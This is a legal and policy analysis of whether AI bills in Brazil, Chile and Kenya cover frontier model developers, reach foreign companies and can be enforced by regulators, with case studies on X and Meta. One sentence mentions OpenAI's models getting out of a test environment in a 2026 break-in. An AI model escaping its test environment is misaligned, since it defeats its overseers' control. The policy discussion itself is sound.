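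Countries can copy the EU's risk tiers much more easily than the technical standards and supervisory authorities behind them, which even the EU did not have ready on time. A 2021 UNESCO survey of 32 African countries, cited in the AU's strategy, found that governments needed both legal frameworks for AI and more expertise among officials, judges and members of parliament.

The main argument for a shared template is bargaining power. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* cites a January 2026 Microsoft report that put the rate of AI use in Kenya at 8.1%. A frontier developer might withdraw a product from Kenya rather than change it for everyone. Withdrawing would be harder if dozens of countries, with over a billion people between them, made the same demand. Common rules would also be cheaper for companies to follow and would let regulators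 share what they learned. African ministers had already asked in 2019 for a working group to study a "common African stance on AI".

This argument is sound, but it depends on what the template contains. If 20 countries copied Kenya's tiers, their regulators could question the hospitals and lenders that use a frontier model, but none would have a clear right to question its developer about dangerous capabilities. A few countries might achieve more by agreeing on one form for reporting serious incidents and one list of questions for model developers. They could start with national rules, without waiting for a treaty.

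## Whether a risk tier covers a frontier model

By itself, a risk tier based on use generally puts no duties on a frontier model's developer, because the model has no single use. The duties fall on whoever puts the model to a high-risk use, usually one of the developer's customers. Each step of this argument has exceptions. The largest is in Brazil's Senate text, which places separate duties on developers of general-purpose and generative AI.

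### Duties that depend on use

Bans, like high-risk duties, often depend on what a system is for. Article 13 of Brazil's bill prohibits systems "with the purpose of" causing certain harms. In January 2026, a Brazilian consumer group asked the government to suspend Grok, xAI's chat assistant, over abusive images of women and children. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, concluded that the ban would not cover Grok because xAI advertises it as a general assistant that gives unfiltered answers.

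The bill also requires developers to prevent such uses, but a system does not enter the prohibited tier if its developer fails to do so. CGI.br proposes letting the regulator class a system as an excessive risk and ban it if formal proceedings show that its developer has repeatedly failed to act. The tier could then cover a general assistant because of its developer's conduct, but only for the listed harms, which do not include helping someone to attack a computer network or build a weapon.

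A legislature could also put a model in the high-risk tier because of what customers might do with it. The EU's member states proposed this in December 2022. Their text would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk use, unless its provider had ruled out all such uses in good faith. Every frontier model would have been high-risk unless its instructions excluded those uses. The requirements would also have been hard to apply, since nobody can test whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose without knowing the purpose. EU legislators wrote separate rules for models instead.

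### When the developer sells the product itself

Frontier developers also sell finished products, and they have the provider's duties for those products themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general chat assistant normally has only transparency duties. But a developer that marketed a version for ranking job applicants would be the provider of a high-risk system. The high-risk requirements include quality standards for training data, so they could affect how the developer trains the model.

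A developer has a lot of control over whether a risk tier covers its model. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes in the instructions and advertising. A developer can leave recruitment and medical products to its customers, or sell a separately trained version for those uses and meet the Act's duties only for that version. Agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, are harder to classify because the same agent could book flights and rank job applicants. An employer that has it rank applicants changes its purpose and may become the provider of a high-risk system.

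Private use leaves a further gap. A woman who asks a general assistant whether her chest pain is urgent is using AI for the same kind of decision as a hospital that uses triage software. She has no duties under the EU Act, because it does not treat people who use AI privately as deployers. Brazil's bill also exempts private, non-economic use. The developer has no high-risk duties either, unless it offers the assistant for that purpose. The objection that developers sell their own products therefore holds for specialised tools but is much weaker for the general assistants and agents that make frontier models widely available.

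### Brazil's duties for general-purpose developers

The Senate text defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale data that can do many different tasks, including some nobody trained it for. It defines generative AI as a model designed to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Today's leading language models meet both definitions. Article 30 also covers a "stand-alone model" (Campos Thomaz's translation), so a company that sells access to a model cannot avoid the duties by arguing that it has not built a system.

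Under Article 29, the developer must document how it built the system and carry out the preliminary assessment that is optional for other companies. In that assessment, the developer must consider the uses it can reasonably expect and apply the criteria for high-risk systems. A developer that knows hospitals use its model would presumably have to include that use.

The effect of such a finding is unclear, but it would more likely make only the hospital's use high-risk than the whole model. Article 14 classes a system as high-risk when somebody uses it for a listed purpose, and the bill has a separate list of duties for general-purpose systems. If the whole model were high-risk, it would need a full impact assessment.

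The separate list is in Article 30 and applies to systems with systemic risk as Brazil's bill defines it. Before releasing such a system commercially, the developer must:

- describe the model and write technical documentation and instructions that other companies can understand;
- document its tests and analyses for identifying and managing reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as is appropriate and technically feasible;
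- document the risks that it could not remove;
- use only lawfully collected data under adequate data governance, and publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources.

Brazil's Article 32 requires a developer that offers a model for other companies to build on to cooperate with those companies for as long as it provides and supports the service. This duty applies whether or not the model has systemic risk. Unlike the EU's law, the article has no exception for developers that forbid high-risk uses, but it limits the duty to the extent of the developer's participation.

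Most of Article 30 follows an earlier European draft rather than the final Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position whose article on foundation models had the same duties on energy use, data governance and risks that remain after development, in very similar words. The final Act added adversarial testing and protection against theft for the most capable models, neither of which Brazil's section on general-purpose AI requires.

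Several senators tried to limit these duties to systems classed as high-risk, through four amendments that Gomes describes in *Complementação de Voto*. He rejected all four because the text already confined the duties to systems with systemic risk. Under the amendments, a developer could have released a general model without these duties unless the model itself was classed as high-risk.

The Senate removed the strongest duty. Article 31 of the committee's draft required the developer of any generative system to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before selling it, and to show regulators evidence of these measures on request. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes deleted the article at the opposition's request, as part of the deal over disinformation. Information integrity was only one of the article's five subjects, which also included fundamental rights and the environment,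 so senators could have deleted the reference to it and kept the duty to reduce the other risks.

The remaining duty is mainly to keep records. A developer could read the item on tests as requiring it only to document whatever tests it ran. A regulator could reasonably answer that documents meant to identify and manage foreseeable risks are worthless without adequate tests. The bill does not settle which reading is correct, and it names no dangerous capability that a developer must test for.

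Article 19, which is among the measures for high-risk systems, requires systems that generate synthetic content to attach an identifier that shows where the content came from. CGI.br reads the article as limited to high-risk systems. On that reading, a general assistant would not have to mark its images.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The EU defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes models with systemic risk as those that match or exceed the most advanced models so far, and it expects this class to change as technology advances and society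 adapts.

Brazil's bill defines systemic risk as possible harm from general-purpose and generative AI that would seriously affect the basic rights of individuals or society. The definition does not mention a model's capabilities or spread, and it has no compute threshold like the EU's or South Korea's.

The difference would matter for a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in encryption. Under the EU's rules, its developer would first check whether the model belongs to the class, usually by the amount of computation used to train it. The developer would then have to test how far the model could help an attacker and whether its safeguards work, even if nobody had yet misused it. Under Brazil's bill, the developer would assess how the system might affect people's rights. The developer could easily connect broken encryption to privacy, or connect help with a biological weapon to the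 right to life. But it could also consider only discrimination and leaks of personal data, and the bill has no specific text that a regulator could cite to show that this is too narrow.

Brazil's definition is better in one respect, because it can cover harmful models far from the frontier. A small image generator that produces fake nude pictures of thousands of schoolgirls has a significant effect on their rights, but training it probably took far less computation than the EU's threshold.

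The bigger weakness of Brazil's bill is that the developer makes the first decision on whether its own system poses systemic risk. In the EU, a model above the threshold is classed as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Brazil's coordinating authority can reclassify AI systems, but the bill grants that power in its rules on risk tiers, which do not mention systemic risk. Data Privacy Brasil proposed several new definitions to the Chamber in 2025 but left the one for systemic risk unchanged.

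### What happens before release

Article 1 of Brazil's bill exempts AI systems and models in research, testing and development before they reach the market or go into service. Tests under real conditions must still comply with the bill. Gomes considered the exemption already broad and so rejected an amendment to widen it.

The wording is close to an exemption in the EU's AI Act, but it exempts more in Brazil. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, model providers' duties cover a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. EU law also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criterion for high-impact capabilities, which can happen during training. Brazil's bill requires no such notice.

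The exemption affects training first. Brazil's laws on data protection, copyright, consumers and the environment still apply to training, but the AI bill does not regulate it until the developer releases the model commercially. The developer must then be able to show that it collected the training data lawfully. Before that release, the bill does not require the developer to tell a Brazilian authority that it is training a model or how large the model will be.

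Data Privacy Brasil has proposed a right for people to object to the use of their personal data for training AI, in response to companies such as Meta and LinkedIn that began training on their users' data by default. The organisation would put this right in Article 5 of the same bill, so a developer could argue that the exemption in Article 1 removes it during development, when an objection would be most useful.

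The exemption also covers tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that found before release that its model could help someone make a weapon would not have to tell anyone then, or later if it cancelled the release. If it did release the model, it would have to document the tests, but Article 30 does not require it to send the document to a regulator. The bill also does not require developers to protect unreleased models against theft. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. If the target had been a Brazilian company, OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply, although a regulator might have answered that the test had become a test under real conditions.

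Models that a company uses only internally fall outside the rules for a different reason. Daily use of a model to write the company's software is hard to call research or testing, so the exemption may not apply. However, the bill defines a developer as someone who builds a system to put it on the market or use it in a service, and a company that builds a model solely for its own staff may not qualify. Even if it does, the duties in Article 30 start only with a commercial release. This gap matters because the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell.

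### A hospital, an interface and an unreleased model

Suppose an American company sells access to a frontier model through an API. A hospital uses the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The company also has a stronger version that only its own staff use. The table shows who would have duties under each text, assuming the duties are in force and the law reaches the company.

| Step | EU AI Act | Brazil's Senate text | Chile's 2024 bill |
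|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells access to the model | The company must document and evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents and prevent theft | The company must assess the system and cooperate with customers; if there is systemic risk, it must also meet Article 30 | No known duty for the model |
| The hospital sorts patients | The hospital has the high-risk duties | The hospital has the high-risk duties; the company must help | The hospital has the stricter duties for health uses |
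| Staff use the stronger version | Usually nobody, with exceptions | Probably nobody | Nobody |

In the EU, the hospital is both the provider and the deployer because it built its own triage system from a general model. As the provider, it must manage risks, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. The *Resenha do Regulamento Inteligência Artificial* says that deployers oversee a system once it is in use and providers monitor how it performs, so the hospital would have to do both. If it is public or provides a public service, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to CGI.br, that includes describing which groups the system could affect and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong. If the hospital had bought a finished triage product, the seller would have the provider's duties.

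Brazil's bill classes as high-risk the use of AI for setting priorities in essential public services, such as medical care, and for assisting diagnosis when there is a significant risk to patients. The hospital would have to test the system, keep records and measure its accuracy. It would also need an impact assessment. It could ask the American company for information for the assessment, but the company could withhold trade secrets. A public hospital would also have to record who used the system, in which case and why.

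The hospital might also count as a developer, because Article 18 gives that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose. Gomes rejected three amendments that would have excluded cases where only the purpose changes, because a new purpose can alter the risk by itself. The hospital could still argue that it has not changed the purpose, since a general-purpose system is meant for any task. The EU Act addresses this argument by expressly including general-purpose systems in its equivalent rule.

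In Chile, the hospital would have the bill's heavier duties for health uses because it would be an "implementer", the term CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* uses for deployers. Those duties will probably disappear if senators adopt the government's replacement for the bill.

EU law could cover the stronger internal version in two cases. Under a recital of the Act, the model rules should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model, unless that use is essential for a product or service for others or affects people's rights. The Commission's guidelines also treat later versions built from the same main training run as one model, so the EU's duties could cover the stronger version if the company made it by training the released model further. A model from a new training run would be much easier to keep outside the rules.

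### Downloadable models

Now suppose the hospital downloads a frontier model that a foreign laboratory has published free of charge. The hospital runs the model on its own computers, and no company in the country sells or supports it.

In the EU, the laboratory is still the provider, and an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the main duties. If the laboratory has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Commission's guidelines instead treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider.

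Brazil's Article 30 also applies to models under free and open-source licences, and the bill's definition of a developer includes those who charge nothing. A developer could object that the article covers only releases for commercial purposes. A university would have a good case, but a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services would have a weaker one. The bill also lets regulators simplify duties for "open and free standards and formats", and they might extend this to open models.

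The hospital would have its usual high-risk duties but might have nobody to help it meet them. Developers must cooperate with users for as long as they provide and support a service, and a laboratory that only publishes a file may not be doing so. The website that hosts the file could count as a distributor, which must check that a system complies with the bill's governance measures. A regulator could then question the website too, but a hosting site is badly placed to judge how a laboratory tested its model.

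A local company could end up with duties meant for the laboratory. If a Brazilian start-up retrained the model slightly and offered it as a general assistant under its own name, it would probably become the developer and might have to summarise training data it had never seen. Under the Commission's guidelines, which avoid this result, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Even then, its duties cover only the change. Brazil's regulators could waive or simplify the start-up's duties, but the laboratory might then be the only company responsible for the model.

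Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so safety checks are most useful before the developer publishes it. Brazil's bill requires the developer to have a record of its tests by publication, but it does not require an outside check or any particular test result.

### Which texts regulate the model itself

The EU's AI Act has the fullest set of duties for frontier models, and South Korea has a narrower rule for very large ones. The laws of Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan and the bills in Chile and Kenya appear to have no duties specifically for frontier models. A few of their general duties could still affect a developer's chat assistant.

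Under the Brazilian Senate's text, a developer that sold a frontier model in Brazil would have to assess the model, whatever its customers did with it. If the developer found systemic risk, it would also have to document its tests and the remaining risks and publish a summary of its training data. The text therefore covers the model, but it requires much less than EU law does. The Chamber could strengthen it considerably by restoring Article 31 and requiring developers to send their test results to the regulator before release, or it could remove the developer's duties altogether by accepting the idea behind the four rejected amendments.

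## Whether the law reaches a developer abroad

It is much easier for a state to extend a law to foreign companies than to enforce it against them, because a state can normally use force only inside its own borders. Brazil and India, which have large AI markets, have more ways to put pressure on a frontier developer than Chile and Kenya do.

### Making a rule, hearing a case and enforcing an order

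International lawyers distinguish between a state's power to make rules for someone (prescriptive jurisdiction), its courts' power to hear a case against them (adjudicative jurisdiction), and its power to make them comply (enforcement jurisdiction).

The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but may not enforce them on another state's territory without permission. Brazil may therefore require an American company to document a model that it sells to Brazilians, but Brazilian officials may not search the company's offices in San Francisco without US permission.

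Courts can often hear cases against companies they cannot coerce. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure lets consumers living in Brazil sue foreign companies there. If the company loses and has no assets in Brazil, the winner must ask a court in another country to recognise the judgment. California, home to several frontier developers, has a statute for recognising foreign money judgments, but it excludes fines and other penalties. A Brazilian consumer might therefore collect damages in California, but Brazil's data protection authority probably could not collect a fine there.

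A state can enforce its orders against a foreign company only if the company has something to lose there. The state can seize assets such as bank balances, summon or prosecute local staff, stop customers' payments, or order internet providers and app stores to cut off the service. Google owns a data centre near Santiago and sells advertising across Latin America, so a Chilean court would have plenty to seize. A developer that bills Chilean subscribers from abroad may have nothing in Chile to seize except the subscribers' upcoming payments.

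A local representative can save the authorities months of serving papers abroad, but gives them no assets to seize unless the law also makes the representative liable for the company's fines.

### The territorial clauses of three bills

| Bill | Place of marketing | Place where the output is used | Domicile | Duty to appoint a representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Senate text | Most duties start when a system goes on the market; the bill covers AI "in Brazil" | Not mentioned | No rule | None |
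| Chile, as introduced in 2024 | Covers providers that market systems in Chile | Covers foreign providers and deployers | Required only of local deployers, importers, distributors and representatives | Representatives defined, but no clear duty to have one |
| Kenya | Defines a provider by the market, without saying whose | Not mentioned | No rule | None |

Brazil's bill has no clause on foreign companies. Campos Thomaz's translation refers only to the development, implementation and use of AI systems in Brazil. The country's data protection law expressly covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in Brazil. A developer with Brazilian subscribers would still struggle to argue that the AI bill doesn't cover it, since the bill counts even a free service as being on the market. The omission matters more if nobody offers the system in Brazil. A Spanish company that used an AI system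 in Madrid to rank applicants for a job in São Paulo could argue that it had used the system only in Spain.

Chile's bill, as the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia (2024) sent it to Congress, would cover that case. Article 2 covers any provider that places a system on the Chilean market. It also covers providers and deployers domiciled abroad if someone uses the system's output in Chile. CNN Chile, however, reported that the bill applies to foreign companies domiciled in Chile. The Chamber may have narrowed the article when it shortened the bill, or CNN Chile may have applied the domicile condition for importers and distributors to everyone.

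The ministry's explanatory message says the output rule is meant to identify someone responsible for the system's use within Chile. The rule cannot do that on its own, because it can cover a foreign provider that has no one in the country. The bill defines an authorised representative as a person domiciled in Chile who has accepted a provider's written mandate, but the definition does not oblige a provider to appoint one. The regulator might have more success with importers, because a Chilean company that sells a system under a foreign company's brand has its own duties and an address in the country.

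Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* reproduces Kenya's definition of a provider as someone who places a system "on the market", but the definition does not specify the Kenyan market. The Commissioner's inspection powers would work against a start-up in Nairobi but not against a laboratory in California. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists collaboration with international bodies among the powers of the Commissioner's office, so the office could ask a foreign regulator for help. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Draws a Line Around AI Use but Not Around Its Value* (2026) argues that the bill regulates the use of AI in Kenya, while companies gather data and train models in places Kenyan law does not fully reach.

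Kenya's draft AI policy would reach much further. It covers foreign providers if people in Kenya access or rely on their systems, or if the outputs have "direct and foreseeable effects" there, according to *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* (Issaias and Khaoma, 2026). The provider need not have aimed its service at Kenya. A developer that refused Kenyan customers might still fall under the policy if a few of them gained access through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

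The policy also proposes that critical systems run on servers in Kenya. That could help enforcement more than the broad wording on foreign providers, because a court can seize a server. But the servers might belong to a local cloud company rather than the developer, and the policy is not binding until Parliament turns it into law.

### Brazil's suspension of X

In April 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, said he would defy orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to block certain accounts. The court was investigating the account holders for spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who had issued the orders, opened an inquiry into Musk and imposed daily fines on X for disobeying. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative, but kept the service available to Brazilians.

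Brazil's Civil Code requires foreign companies authorised to operate in the country to keep a representative there. On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. X refused, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block the network in Brazil. Anyone who used a VPN to get around the block risked a fine of R$50,000 a day. Moraes also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but soon withdrew that instruction. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the block on 2 September.

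X did not have enough money in Brazil to cover its fines, so Moraes froze the local accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet provider, on the grounds that Musk controlled both businesses. Starlink at first refused to block X for its own customers, then complied. On 13 September the court transferred R$18.35 million to the treasury, about R$11 million of it from Starlink, and released the accounts.

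Five days later X became available again to many Brazilians after it routed its traffic through another company's servers. X called this inadvertent, but Moraes fined it a further R$5 million for each day of access. X then blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid the rest of its fines. The fines totalled R$28.6 million, or about US$5.2 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days.

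The case shows that Brazil can make a large foreign company obey even after the company has closed its local office. A suspension could hurt a frontier developer at least as much as it hurt X, because users of a blocked chat assistant can switch to a competitor the same day and may not come back, whereas X's users lost a network where their contacts were. Brazil also froze Starlink's accounts, and it could try the same method against Musk's AI company xAI, which has belonged to Starlink's owner, SpaceX, since February 2026. A court would have little reason to seize money from OpenAI's large commercial partners in Brazil for OpenAI's fines, because they are separate companies.

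However, X's duty was much simpler than most duties in an AI law. Anyone could check whether an account was still visible in Brazil, and X could hide it there without changing the service elsewhere. A duty to manage a model's risks is harder to verify, and to comply, a developer might have to retrain a model it sells worldwide. The orders also came from a Supreme Court justice in a politically charged investigation. A regulator enforcing paperwork duties would probably not act as fast or go as far.

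The method does not always work. In February 2025 Moraes suspended the video platform Rumble, which also had no representative in Brazil. Rumble had little business there to lose and sued him in Florida instead of complying. A federal judge there found that Rumble did not have to follow Moraes's orders in the United States, because nobody had served them through the treaty procedures.

### Kenya's rulings on Meta

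Daniel Motaung moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor to Facebook's owner, Meta. In May 2022 he sued both companies over working conditions and his dismissal after he tried to organise a union. Meta asked the employment court to remove it from the case, arguing that it was neither resident nor trading in Kenya. Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023, finding that Meta was a proper party.

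More than 180 moderators brought a second case in 2023, claiming that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Meta's next contractor had blacklisted them. The employment court again found that it could hear the case against Meta. In an interim order that June, it treated Meta as the moderators' real employer and told the companies to provide them with psychological care. The moderators soon returned to court, complaining that the companies had not obeyed. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld the rulings in both cases that Meta could be sued in Kenya.

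In a third case, Abrham Meareg, an Ethiopian whose father was murdered after hostile posts about him on Facebook, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022 with a human rights researcher and a Kenyan organisation. They said Facebook's algorithm had promoted hatred during the war in northern Ethiopia, and they asked for a compensation fund and changes to the algorithm. Meta again argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction. The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025 and let the case go forward.

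The courts have decided only that they can hear the claims, not whether Meta broke the law. If a Kenyan court ordered Meta to redesign an algorithm, it would still need a way to enforce the order. But the rulings make it harder for a foreign developer to escape a lawsuit by having no office in Kenya. OpenAI has also used Sama's workers in Kenya, to label violent and abusive text for a safety filter, so its position could resemble Meta's in the two labour cases.

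Employing contractors gives a Kenyan court a reason to hear claims about their work, but not necessarily claims about how the developer tests its models. The Ethiopian case is a closer precedent for claims about testing because it concerns the effects of software that engineers designed abroad. But all three cases rest on existing rights and duties, so a Kenyan who sued a frontier developer for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities would first need a law that required the test.

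### Comply, cut back, delay or leave

A developer will normally obey a law if leaving the market would cost more than complying. India is hard to leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there, and the company had already announced an office in New Delhi. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru the same month and called India its second-largest market. In August 2025 OpenAI ranked Brazil among its top three countries by weekly use and planned an office in São Paulo.

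Developers earn little revenue in India relative to their number of users there. The market research company Sensor Tower estimated that India accounted for about a fifth of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 but only about 1% of in-app spending. Starting in November 2025, OpenAI gave Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan. A developer that left India would mainly lose future customers and the data and feedback from current users. That is still a strong reason to stay, though a weaker one for a company short of cash.

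Brazil's bill shows why the threat of suspension matters more than the fines. Under Article 50, a company can be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation. A developer earning R$1 billion a year there would face a maximum fine of R$20 million for one violation. A suspension as long as X's would cost it about R$107 million in lost sales, even if every customer came back.

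The cost of complying depends on the duty. A developer can translate existing documents and appoint a representative cheaply, so it will probably do both. In early 2025, after South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns, the Chinese developer DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law and suspended new downloads of its app. Downloads resumed about two months later. In Italy, however, DeepSeek told the data protection authority that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

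If a country's law would require changes to the model, the developer may offer a less capable version there instead. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from companies and individuals based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but let them use the text-only versions. The country then gets a weaker product and has no influence on how the developer builds the full one.

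Developers also often delay launches. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and Meta responded by suspending its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted its order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier for them to object. Meta launched its assistant in Brazil that October. The order therefore changed Meta's conduct, but Brazil went without the product for a few months. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in Brazil or the EU until July. Questions from the Irish regulator explain the European delay, but the reason for the Brazilian one is less clear.

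Most of Brazil's bill would take effect two years after publication, but its rules for general-purpose and generative AI would apply after 180 days. A developer with a new model due around then would have little time to decide whether to launch it before the rules apply, finish the paperwork, or leave Brazil out of the first release.

Leaving is more plausible in smaller markets. Many of the costs of complying, such as hiring lawyers and preparing documents, are about the same for 20 million potential customers as for 200 million. Chile's population is about a tenth of Brazil's, and Kenyans on average have much less to spend on subscriptions than Brazilians. Both countries could reduce the cost, and make a developer more likely to stay, by accepting documents written for the EU. According to Issaias and Khaoma, Kenya's draft policy would allow something similar by letting the minister recognise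 compliance with an equivalent foreign regime.

### Blocking a model

As a last resort, a government can cut off access, as Indonesia and Malaysia briefly did with Grok in January 2026. Article 50 of Brazil's bill would let the authorities partly or fully suspend the development, supply or operation of an AI system. But they could not stop development in California, and they would probably need a court order to make internet providers block the service.

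Much of the harm from blocking a service falls on local users. In December 2015 a Brazilian judge ordered a 48-hour block of WhatsApp, which about 100 million people in the country used, and an appeal court ended it after around 12 hours. X had fewer Brazilian users, about 20 million, and more than two million people, mostly Brazilians, joined its rival Bluesky within days of the suspension. People who chat with an AI assistant could switch as easily, but a hospital whose triage software runs on the blocked model would have to connect the software to another model and test it again. The authorities could exempt such customers or give them time to switch, though this would also reduce the pressure on the developer.

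People can also get around a block on a developer's website and app. They can use VPNs, as many Brazilians did in 2024 despite the threat of fines, buy access from resellers, or use other companies' products that run on the same model. People in China still get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, although neither company offers its services there and the state filters the internet heavily. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to access Claude, partly through commercial resellers.

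How much these gaps matter depends on what the block is for. If Brazil wants to make a developer appoint a representative or hand over documents, it only needs to cut off enough paying customers, and most companies will not break the law to keep using one supplier. If it wants to stop people from using the model for something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, the block is much less useful, because attackers are the most likely to get around it.

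Downloadable models are even harder to control. A government can block the website that hosts a model, but not the copies that people already have. The developer may earn nothing in the country, so a block gives it little reason to comply. Chile's bill as introduced mostly does not try to regulate such models. It exempts AI components released under free and open-source licences unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

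## Whether regulators could enforce it

A regulator with little money can enforce a simple order against a large technology company, as Brazil's data protection authority showed in 2024. Checking whether a developer has tested a frontier model properly is much harder. The authorities that would enforce the proposed AI laws in Brazil, Chile and Kenya are not equipped to make such checks, and Chile's does not exist yet.

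### What enforcement takes

Suppose a law requires developers to test every new model for its ability to help people break into computer networks, and one developer runs only a superficial test. The regulator would first have to find out, but test records, unlike privacy policies, are not public. It would have to rely on compulsory reports, whistleblowers, complaints from companies that build on the model, or an incident that has already done damage. Brazil's bill does not require developers to submit their test records, so its regulator would have to know when to ask for them.

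Officials must then judge whether the test was good enough, and do so quickly, because a developer may replace the model within months. They need computing power, access to versions of the model without its safety filters, and staff who have run such tests. Those staff can earn far more at the companies they would be supervising.

The regulator also needs the legal power to demand documents, examine the model, order changes and impose a penalty larger than the cost of complying. Finally, it needs its own government to support it when the developer or the developer's home government objects.

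Some duties are easier to enforce. One official can check in an afternoon whether a company has appointed a representative or published a summary of its training data. But the duties most likely to change how a developer builds or tests a model need the most expertise to enforce.

### Staff and budgets

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 in July 2026. The table compares the office with three bodies in the Global South.

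| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) | 157 civil servants in 2025 | About R$15.6 million (US$2.7 million) planned for 2026, excluding most salaries |
| Chile's planned data protection agency | 19 at first, later 30 plus its council | 1,721 million pesos (about US$1.7 million) in its first year |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Draws on universities and research institutes | About ₹205 million over five years for the programme it belongs to |

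Brazil's data protection authority is growing, but its discretionary budget fell from R$38.1 million in 2022 to R$14.0 million in 2025, according to *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, by its president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho (2025). The amount planned for 2026 was the smallest among the twelve federal regulators he listed and less than half the film agency's. He estimated that the authority needed about R$39 million that year to expand as planned.

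ANPD expected 213 temporary staff in 2026, on contracts of up to five years, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). Congress has also created 200 permanent specialist posts, which ANPD must fill through a public competition. Congress did so by converting 797 vacant clerical posts, according to the annex to Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 15352* (2026). Palhares and Villela estimate in *Cronologia* (2026) that total staff could exceed 400 in 2026, well above the AI Office's 2025 figure.

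That comparison overstates Brazil's capacity, because the new staff will also have to supervise the use of personal data across the economy and enforce a 2025 law on children's safety online. ANPD's direct experience with AI developers includes a test programme for three start-ups. An ANPD technical note proposes AI as one of four priorities for 2026 and 2027, but only where it involves personal data, which would mostly exclude a model's ability to find software flaws.

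India's institute, which the government announced in January 2025, has even less authority. It works through universities and research institutes, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or a document. It could become the technical arm of a future regulator, but on its present budget it would depend on developers' goodwill. No current staff or budget figures are available for Kenya's data commissioner. The bill in Kenya's Senate would put a separate commissioner in charge of AI, whose office would have to be built from scratch.

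### Chile's missing supervisor

The data protection agency that would enforce Boric's AI bill was due to start work on 1 December 2026, when the 2024 data protection law was to take effect. In mid-November Congress passed a bill postponing that date to 15 October 2027 (Zecchetto, 2026, *Congreso despacha proyecto que posterga la entrada en vigencia de la ley*).

The government had asked for a delay until December 2027. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the aim was to give companies and public bodies time to adapt and the agency time to write its rules. The second reason is a good one, because under the original law the President would have appointed the agency's council only in the last 60 days before the law took effect. An official advisory commission had called this timetable unrealistic in its *Primer informe de la Comisión de Implementación* (Comisión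 Asesora Ministerial, 2025), which listed eleven sets of rules and procedures that the agency needed to settle beforehand.

The postponement bill brings the council appointments forward, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). It also enlarges the council from three members to five. El Mostrador's column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to appoint the council and set up the agency. The appointments may take some negotiation, since they need the support of two-thirds of the senators. That rule and the non-renewable six-year terms should make the councillors harder for a minister to control. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* describes both rules and reports that the Senate backed the bill by 33 votes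 to 6.

More time will not make the agency much bigger. The advisory commission calculated that Chile would spend US$0.09 per inhabitant on it, compared with US$0.48 for its counterpart in France and US$1.69 in the United Kingdom. The commission asked for 50 staff and 4,178 million pesos in the first year. Even with that staff, the unit for inspections and investigations would have had eight people to cover every company and public body in the country. Minsegpres' minutes, *Acta decimoquinta sesion* (2025), record that a minister in Boric's government later told the commission the planned budget would stand.

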